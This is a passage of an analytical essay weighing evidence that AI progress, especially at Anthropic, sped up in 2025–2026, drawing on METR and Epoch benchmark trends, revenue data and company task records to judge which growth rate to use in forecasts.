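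Revenue shows the same effect. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that as Anthropic's share of AI revenue grows, the growth rate of total AI revenue has been moving towards Anthropic's long-run rate of tenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81 times. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it has most of the market and can take little more from its rivals. The same question applies to capability, because a company that has caught up can no longer copy what others have worked out.

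### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR believes that most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain guess that the share is perhaps 80%. If that is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, which is now 1.9 times what it was. Without AI's help, the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

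METR is more confident about one alternative explanation, having found that the computing power used for training had not started to grow faster. The required change in research is therefore larger than the headline figure. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.30 of that with training compute held constant. If the remaining 0.25 stayed the same while total progress rose 1.9-fold, the algorithmic part would have to grow from 0.30 to about 0.80, or 2.7 times. This split is very uncertain (the algorithmic part could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5) and describes the whole industry, so it gives only a rough idea for Anthropic.

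Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents gave them little thought. The answers are still compatible with a company-wide speedup of 1.9 times, because by Amdahl's law that is the overall speedup when about half of the work becomes 12 times as fast and the rest is unchanged.

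The timing fits less well with AI as the cause. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, when the measured break occurred, and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, other causes started the acceleration and AI has since largely replaced them. A growing contribution from AI should also make the curve steepen month by month, but a year of scores is too short to distinguish that from a single bend. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

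Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that details of what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

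According to thezvi, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Those expectations make a wishful reading of the data less likely, but they don't help outsiders decide between the possible causes. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

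### Work outside the benchmarks

All of these accelerations come from tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI stresses that its three accelerating measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can use automatic marking to train models as well as to test them. The measures also overlap, so their speeding up together is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is part of both the ECI and the mathematics index, and the AECI follows the ECI's design.

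Estimates that use the same method can also share its errors. Ho and colleagues think their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because very few models have done well on them so far. A model that starts to solve one of these benchmarks may therefore be scored too highly, which would make the most recent part of the trend too steep. The difficulty estimate should become more accurate as more models do well, so a real acceleration should still appear in later revisions of the index.

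Naam instead uses company records of real work. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI systems' monthly success rates from January to July on research tasks of different lengths, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released similar data for one period. From these data, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes long at Google.

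Horizons inferred from the ECI are 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours). Part of this gap comes from the people used for comparison. Company researchers are specialists, who may do a task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's figures. That would still leave a gap of three or four times, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

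A constant gap would be consistent with a speed-up, since it leaves the doubling time unchanged. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the same benchmark gain will bring smaller and smaller practical gains.

Four months is a short record for such a conclusion. At a doubling time of four months, the horizon should have doubled only once, and a few failures on short tasks shift an 80% horizon a lot. The tasks also change from month to month. Researchers who get a better model will probably give it harder work, so its success rate on half-hour tasks could stay flat while it becomes more useful. To avoid this problem, OpenAI would have to save a sample of old assignments and rerun them with each new model.

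### Which rate to project

For mathematics, programming and similar tasks, the evidence for a faster rate since 2024 is strong enough to use that rate in forecasts. The faster rate appears in both the ECI and the time horizons, has lasted about two years, and predicted later models more accurately than a straight line did. An average over the whole record would now be too low. Over three years, projecting Ho and colleagues' later slope instead of their single line gives an expected time horizon about 4.7 times as long.

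The 2025 acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and it has not been shown that the whole industry sped up as much. If the frontier sped up by a factor of 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, it would gain about 39 ECI points in two years instead of 28. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the extra 11 points would make the horizon about 4.7 times as long. A forecaster could reasonably use the 2024 rate as the central case and the faster rate as an alternative. Neither rate is a safe guide to how quickly AI will improve at work that computers can't grade, because no comparable long record exists for such work.
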